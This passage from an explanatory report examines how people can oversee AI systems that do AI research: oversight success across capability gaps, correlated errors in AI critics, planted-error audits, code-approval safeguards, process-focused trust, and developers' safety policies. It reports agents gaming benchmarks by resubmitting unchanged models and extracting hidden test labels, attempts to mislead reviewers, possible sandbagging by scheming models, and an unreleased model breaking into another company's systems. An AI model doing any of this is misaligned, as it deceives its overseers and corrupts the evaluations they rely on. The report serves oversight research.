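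In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A company that tested its review tool only once, on new staff, could therefore be using a tool that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

Jain and colleagues also divided the work by confidence, letting the AI decide when it was sure and people with quotations decide the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The method depends on the AI being less sure when it is wrong. On the three deception tests in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. A reviewer of the deception training set would do better to pick conversations at random, or by type, than to rely on a helper to pass on the difficult ones.

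### When the model is much stronger than its overseer

Help that works today may fail when the proposer is far more capable than the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as that gap widens. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model a rating of the kind used in chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, the overseer wins with probability

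1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, that chance is 1 in 11. A developer might do better with a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues estimated the following chances of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

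| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the true answer | 51.7% (chance is 50%) |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. The debate figure is hardly better than guessing, so it isn't evidence that debate is the safest method.

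Adding links doesn't always help, and a long chain can't make up for a task that favours the opponent. If the overseer and opponent would be evenly matched at equal general ability, one link spanning a 400-point gap in that ability succeeds 9% of the time. With two links of 200 points, each link succeeds 24% of the time and the whole chain 6%. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one link succeeds 50% of the time. With two links, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%, but with four links the whole chain's success rate falls to 52%.

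The percentages rest on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues used ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard to measure general ability, assumed that skill at each game rises linearly with it without levelling off, and treated the links as independent. The opponents were models instructed, rather than trained, to deceive, and no people took part. The results are therefore a poor forecast for any real review, but developers can use the method to compare review tasks by measuring whether overseers or opponents gain more from greater general ability.

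### Helpers that share the proposer's mistakes

An AI critic is unlikely to be independent of the AI that proposed the change. If the proposer left out deception by omission because it treats deception as stating falsehoods, a critic with similar training may overlook it for the same reason.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. Then the chance that both miss a given fault is

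*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 20% of problems, they would both miss 4% when their errors are independent and 8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.25. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found about that much correlation in the answers of 15 open models judging the same claims.

Correlations are much higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the two checkers' misses were as strongly correlated as those errors, 16% of faults would get past both, and the second checker would add little to the first.

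Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Using a critic from another company is sensible, but the study of 15 models found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but didn't remove the blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, because the readings were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

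A mix of models can still make discussion among AI judges more useful. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion on panels drawn from different models. On panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, and judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it.

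People could be the more independent check, since they make different kinds of mistakes from the AI. In one of the deception tests Xu and colleagues used, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Across all tasks, however, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and nothing reliably indicated which questions those were. The participants were members of the public, so experts might add more.

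### Testing the reviewer and the helper together

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to test whether help works on questions that people judge badly. One is to use questions that experts can answer and the reviewers cannot. A developer could give non-experts the deception training set with a critic, a debate or a list of parts, and compare their verdicts with those of specialists who had studied it at length. Finished research projects can also be used if their results are too recent for the helper to have learned them in training. In both cases, the developer learns how far the help closes a known gap, but has to assume that the same help would work where the experts themselves are wrong.

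Another proposal would give reviewers less evidence to read and fewer connections to keep track of. An AI agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to preserve as much of what it found as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the condensed version would score well if the predictions were right. But if the original papers all share a mistaken assumption, a faithful condensation will reproduce their mistaken conclusions and still score well.

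Planted errors test the whole review at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. The same can be done with training data. Suppose a colleague slips 20 false replies into the 5,000 conversations, and the reviewer and critic find 16 of them along with 48 errors that were there already. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is

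48 × 20/16 = 60,

which leaves 12 still in the set. If real errors are only half as easy to find, the same 48 would imply 120 in total, with 72 remaining. The colleague therefore has to imitate the proposer's own mistakes closely. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differed from natural ones, and were generally harder for people to catch.

The colleague could also plant gaps, for example by removing every conversation about one kind of deception from a training set that covers several, and then see whether the reviewer and the helper notice.

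## Approval steps, records and trust in the proposer

Planting errors in finished work shows how much its reviewers miss. Reviewers can also look at how the proposer produced the work, for example whether it explained its method before or after seeing the results. They can often check such details in the records, even when nobody can say whether the change itself is a good idea.

### Four safeguards in the August study

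In August, Chen and colleagues made every method pass through the same safeguards before it could get a score.

The agent first wrote a short paper on its method, covering the reasoning, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze the paper before training and later posted it word for word beside the score, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result. One agent planned to reduce sycophancy by training a model to prefer answers that held firm when a user pushed back, and wrote that it expected the effect to carry over to new questions. If the method had helped on only one benchmark, the agent could not have claimed afterwards that this was its aim. Unsuccessful methods have papers too, so a reviewer can count the attempts and allow for luck in the best score.

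Two AI monitors then read the code. One checked that the method used no benchmark data, no training data copied from the agent or a frontier model, and no larger model to generate data. The other compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. This comparison catches careless descriptions as well as dishonest ones, such as a paper that describes 1,000 home-made examples when the code also loads a second file. But the agents and the first monitor both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

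Approval applied only to the exact code that the monitors had read. An agent that edited its code needed a new approval, and the evaluator scored only approved code. Without this rule, an agent could get a harmless version approved and run another, or fix a bug after approval and unknowingly change the method. The rule doesn't stop an agent from resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, which was the most common kind of cheating in the study.

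The last safeguard stored the held-out test data under a separate user account, and the operating system stopped the agents' account from reading it. Agents submitted a trained model and got back only overall scores. The April agents had found the right labels by changing one prediction at a time, which is much harder to do with a whole model. But the August benchmarks came from public datasets, and the agents knew the names of their target benchmarks and could search the web. File permissions can't prevent an agent from downloading a public dataset, so the study also needed the monitor's ban on benchmark data.

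AI monitors, not people, gave all of these approvals. A method could pass every check and still be a poor choice, as the losses in instruction-following showed. The safeguards make it more likely that a score comes from the method described in the paper, but someone still has to decide whether the score justifies adopting the method.

### Where people step in at MiniMax

According to MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), researchers set the goals and plan the experiments. The company's M2.7 model then monitors training runs, reads logs, investigates odd measurements, fixes code and adjusts settings. It handles 30% to 50% of the team's daily workload on such iterations. Researchers can guide it by chat, and they review its output before major decisions. Between reviews, the model can continue with limited analysis on its own.

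A lot depends on which decisions count as major, but MiniMax's description of the system doesn't define the term. For example, lowering a grader's pass mark to rescue a stalled run changes what the model learns from every later score, but it might look like a routine adjustment.

MiniMax let M2.7 work for much longer without human involvement. It asked the model to improve an internal programming scaffold, which is the software that passes text to a model and carries out its commands. The model went through 100 rounds of analysing failures, changing the code and testing the result. Its changes included a way to detect when an agent is stuck in a loop, and performance on the company's own tests rose by 30%.

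A person who reviews only the final version has 100 rounds of changes to check at once. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The people running the AskALCF support chatbot decided on every edit separately, but they had only 12 to consider.

M2.7 also wrote all the code for the workspace in which the agent runs, including its evaluation tools and safety guardrails. The proposer therefore built some of the tools used to judge its own proposals. The August study avoided this problem by keeping the evaluator out of the agents' reach. Researchers at MiniMax should review the evaluation tools and guardrails more closely than the rest of the code, because a fault in them could affect every later result.

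### What one reviewer could read

Chen and colleagues required written papers because their agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Reading them all would also take too long. At one hour per method, one person would need

1,601 / 40 ≈ 40 working weeks.

A team of five agents produced about 160 methods in a run of at most 48 hours. At an hour per method, ten people would need two eight-hour days to read them. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, reading all 1,601 methods would cost about $240,000. The agents in the ten main runs cost no more than about $9,600 in model fees.

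A reviewer could instead read 100 methods chosen at random, which takes two and a half weeks. If *k* of the 1,601 methods have some fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − 100/1,601)^*k*.

| Fault | Methods affected | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in 5% of methods | 80 | 99% |
| Cheating of any kind confirmed in the study | 39 | 92% |
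| An attempt to mislead the proposal reviewer | 8 | 40% |
| One uniquely harmful method | 1 | 6% |

Sampling works well for finding common mistakes but can easily miss a rare, serious one. If only one of the 1,601 methods is harmful, the reviewer would have to read about 1,520 of them for a 95% chance of including it. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 methods is still consistent with about 45 faulty ones in the full set.

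These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises a fault when they read it. A rerun of an unchanged model may look normal in the paper. If the reviewer recognised only half of the cheating, the chance of finding any of it would fall from 92% to 71%.

Most of the methods will never go into use, so it makes sense to start with those that might. Reviewing the top three methods for each of the ten failures would take 30 hours and would cover the only confirmed cheat that ranked in the top three. Unusual methods should come next. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the reviewer could read a few of those and then the handful that did something else. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would mainly test the monitors.

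### Judging the process instead of the product

When there is too much work to read, or nobody can tell whether it is right, a reviewer may have to rely on what is known about its author. Carlsmith calls this "process-focused" evaluation. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, which is "output-focused" evaluation. Someone who can't follow the physics can consider the authors' reputations and whether other experts reviewed the book.

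Most real judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. Suppose that a truthful suspect would tell a story this convincing 90% of the time and an ordinary liar 10% of the time. If the detective started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Bob was truthful, the story raises it to 90%. If Bob were a superintelligence that could lie this well 90% of the time, the chance would stay at 50%. A proposal that looks good is therefore weaker evidence if its author could easily have made a bad one look just as good.

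Code review also depends on trust in the proposer. A manager's checks may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden. They are still adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. People usually have such evidence about their colleagues, but Carlsmith points out that it may be harder to get about an AI system. Experts who can judge each other's alignment research might therefore be worse at judging the same research from an AI.

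Researchers can gather such evidence by studying how a model behaves across many tasks, or by looking inside it for signs of what it is trying to do. Both methods become more important as the output gets harder to judge. But even perfect knowledge of the model's intentions would not establish that its proposal is right, because a proposer can be sincere and still wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were.

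A scheming model could make the behavioural evidence unreliable by acting well wherever it expected people to look. It might also hold back good research it could do, and reviewing the research it did submit would not reveal this. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of judging the process.

### From gradable tasks to ungradable ones

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, proposes training good research habits where people can recognise them and relying on the model to keep them elsewhere:

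1. Agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment.
2. People score how well the agents respond to evidence and identify important uncertainties.
3. The developer trains several agents under slightly different conditions, to reduce the effect of the graders' biases.
4. When an important question comes up, such as whether to release a model, the agents do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and give a combined answer.

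Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone without placing it on the target. The agents' advice only has to improve on the conclusions people would reach without it. But the agents must start out roughly honest and stay that way as the work gets harder. If they mainly pursue high scores, they may look like careful researchers during training and stop being careful when nobody can tell.

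No one can directly measure whether the habits carry over to tasks that people can't grade. If people could grade the agents' answer about releasing a model, they wouldn't need to rely on habits learned from tasks about student loans.

Carlsmith replies that people can test a model on the closest tasks they can still grade. If they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model at level 1 and see how it does at level 2. Clymer suggests training agents without any data from after 2020 and checking whether they make superhuman forecasts and rediscover the main results of later research. That would test original research against known answers, but current models have already been trained on those answers, so the developer would have to train a separate model for the test and assume that the model it actually uses behaves the same way.

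Both tests also leave out whether the agent expects people to find its mistakes, which may matter more than difficulty. If an agent admits its mistakes 95% of the time at level 1 and 90% at level 2, a linear extrapolation gives 85% at level 3. But if the agent admits mistakes because it expects people to find them, the rate at level 3 could be far lower, and the first two results would not reveal this.

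One commenter on Clymer's post also says that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate. Hiding the difference would mean withholding a lot of knowledge, which could make the agent much less useful. A developer could instead use graders who can't judge level 2 and keep experts' answers in reserve. This would be a fairer test, as long as the agent didn't suspect that experts were involved. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 show that a model's beliefs about its grader can strongly affect what it does.

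These tests are still useful because a model can fail them. If a model's good habits break down between levels 1 and 2, there is little reason to trust them at level 3. A pass is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on whether the model could tell that someone would check.

Clymer also argues that societies have often corrected their mistakes over time even though human researchers have mixed motives too, and that agents could monitor one another in a similar way. The same commenter replies that people have much more experience with how other people go wrong than with how AI systems do. A model that respects the law today might not keep the same goals after years of independent research.

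Another commenter distinguishes deferring to AI systems from using them to speed up research. Agents that could do a week's machine-learning work but had few interesting ideas might make safety research 5 to 10 times faster, if they were cheap and fast enough. Others doubt that enough of the important work consists of such tasks to allow that speedup. Still, a reviewer can use and check an agent's experiments without letting the agent decide whether to release a model.

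### Explanations that people can follow

A proposal is legible if a person can follow how the change is supposed to work. Chen and colleagues enforced this by giving no score to any method without an adequate paper. A developer can also train a model to be legible. In one design, a strong model solves problems with known answers and explains its solutions. A weaker model reads each explanation and judges whether the solution is right. The strong model gets a reward if the solution is right and the weaker model accepts it. A second copy of the strong model gets a reward for wrong solutions that the weaker model accepts, which gives the weaker model practice at catching them.

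This training needs known answers, so developers would again have to rely on the habit carrying over. Clear writing can also make a false claim more convincing. Suppose that half of all proposals are right, and that reviewers approve 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 70% of the approved proposals are right. If better explanations raise those approval rates to 90% and 50%, the share falls to

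0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

Reviewers would approve more good proposals and feel that they understood them better, while each approval became less reliable.

In the August study, the agent that proposed the winning method for deception gave a plausible explanation that turned out to be partly wrong. It predicted in its paper that the formatting examples in the training data would let the change work "without a capability tax", but instruction-following fell. A reader could easily have accepted the argument, but the prediction was specific and the agent could not edit it later, so anyone could compare it with the result. Reviewers could ask for at least one such prediction, expressed as a number, in every proposal.

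Not every claim can be tested this way. A commenter on Clymer's post says that critics who call AI research "slop" mean it is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The commenter wrote in early 2025 that, in their experience with mathematics and unusual algorithms, finding and fixing a model's mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. Models have since improved a great deal at both, but there is still no proof checker for conceptual arguments about honesty.

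### What developers require before a change goes ahead

The leading developers' published safety frameworks mostly concern whole models, not individual changes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's page about it. The policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development or release can continue. If the argument for continuing relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it too.

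An AI-made change can therefore go into use long before it appears in such a report, if it appears at all. Ordinary code review is a more immediate check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block an action. It also describes a review process before internal deployment and includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

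The policy is stricter about AI systems that can automate research. Anthropic reaches the threshold if the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", or if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Past this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also recommends that every developer that reaches the threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence of their own safety.

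Anthropic has not promised to follow that recommendation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

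Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold also depends partly on judgement. The policy before the rewrite had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In early February, Anthropic said that ruling out that lower threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the current threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it called uncertain, and that it did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold.

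The two statements are compatible, but the difference could affect outside review. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Under that wording, a decision based on future models would not by itself trigger a review of current models. METR has already reviewed the automated-research section of the August report, using a private version. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any findings depended on what was removed.

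OpenAI's rules also depend on a model's capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level can't go into use until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This matters for self-improvement because a model can help change its successor without ever being released. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one unreleased model had broken into another company's systems and another had possibly reached the Critical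 level for cybersecurity.

Some proposals would regulate the process of self-improvement more directly. The Chinese article *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", Huxiu, 2026) criticises both companies for basing their rules on capabilities and catastrophic risk instead of breaking up the loop in which AI improves AI. It proposes five levels.

| What the AI does | What the proposal would require |
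|---|---|
| Ordinary research assistance | Nothing extra |
| Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
| Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the strictest security and joint international assessment for any experiment |

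People would have to approve every major change before deployment, and no single system could control the whole loop of proposing, making and evaluating changes. Developers would also have to keep logs that nobody could alter.

Real systems don't fit neatly into these levels. The August agents worked towards a fixed score, which suggests the second level, but they also formed their own hypotheses, which suggests the third. Jackson addresses the same problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The proposal's approval rule would also need to define a major change. Otherwise a company could satisfy the rule by having people approve a few large decisions while its agents made thousands of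 small ones.
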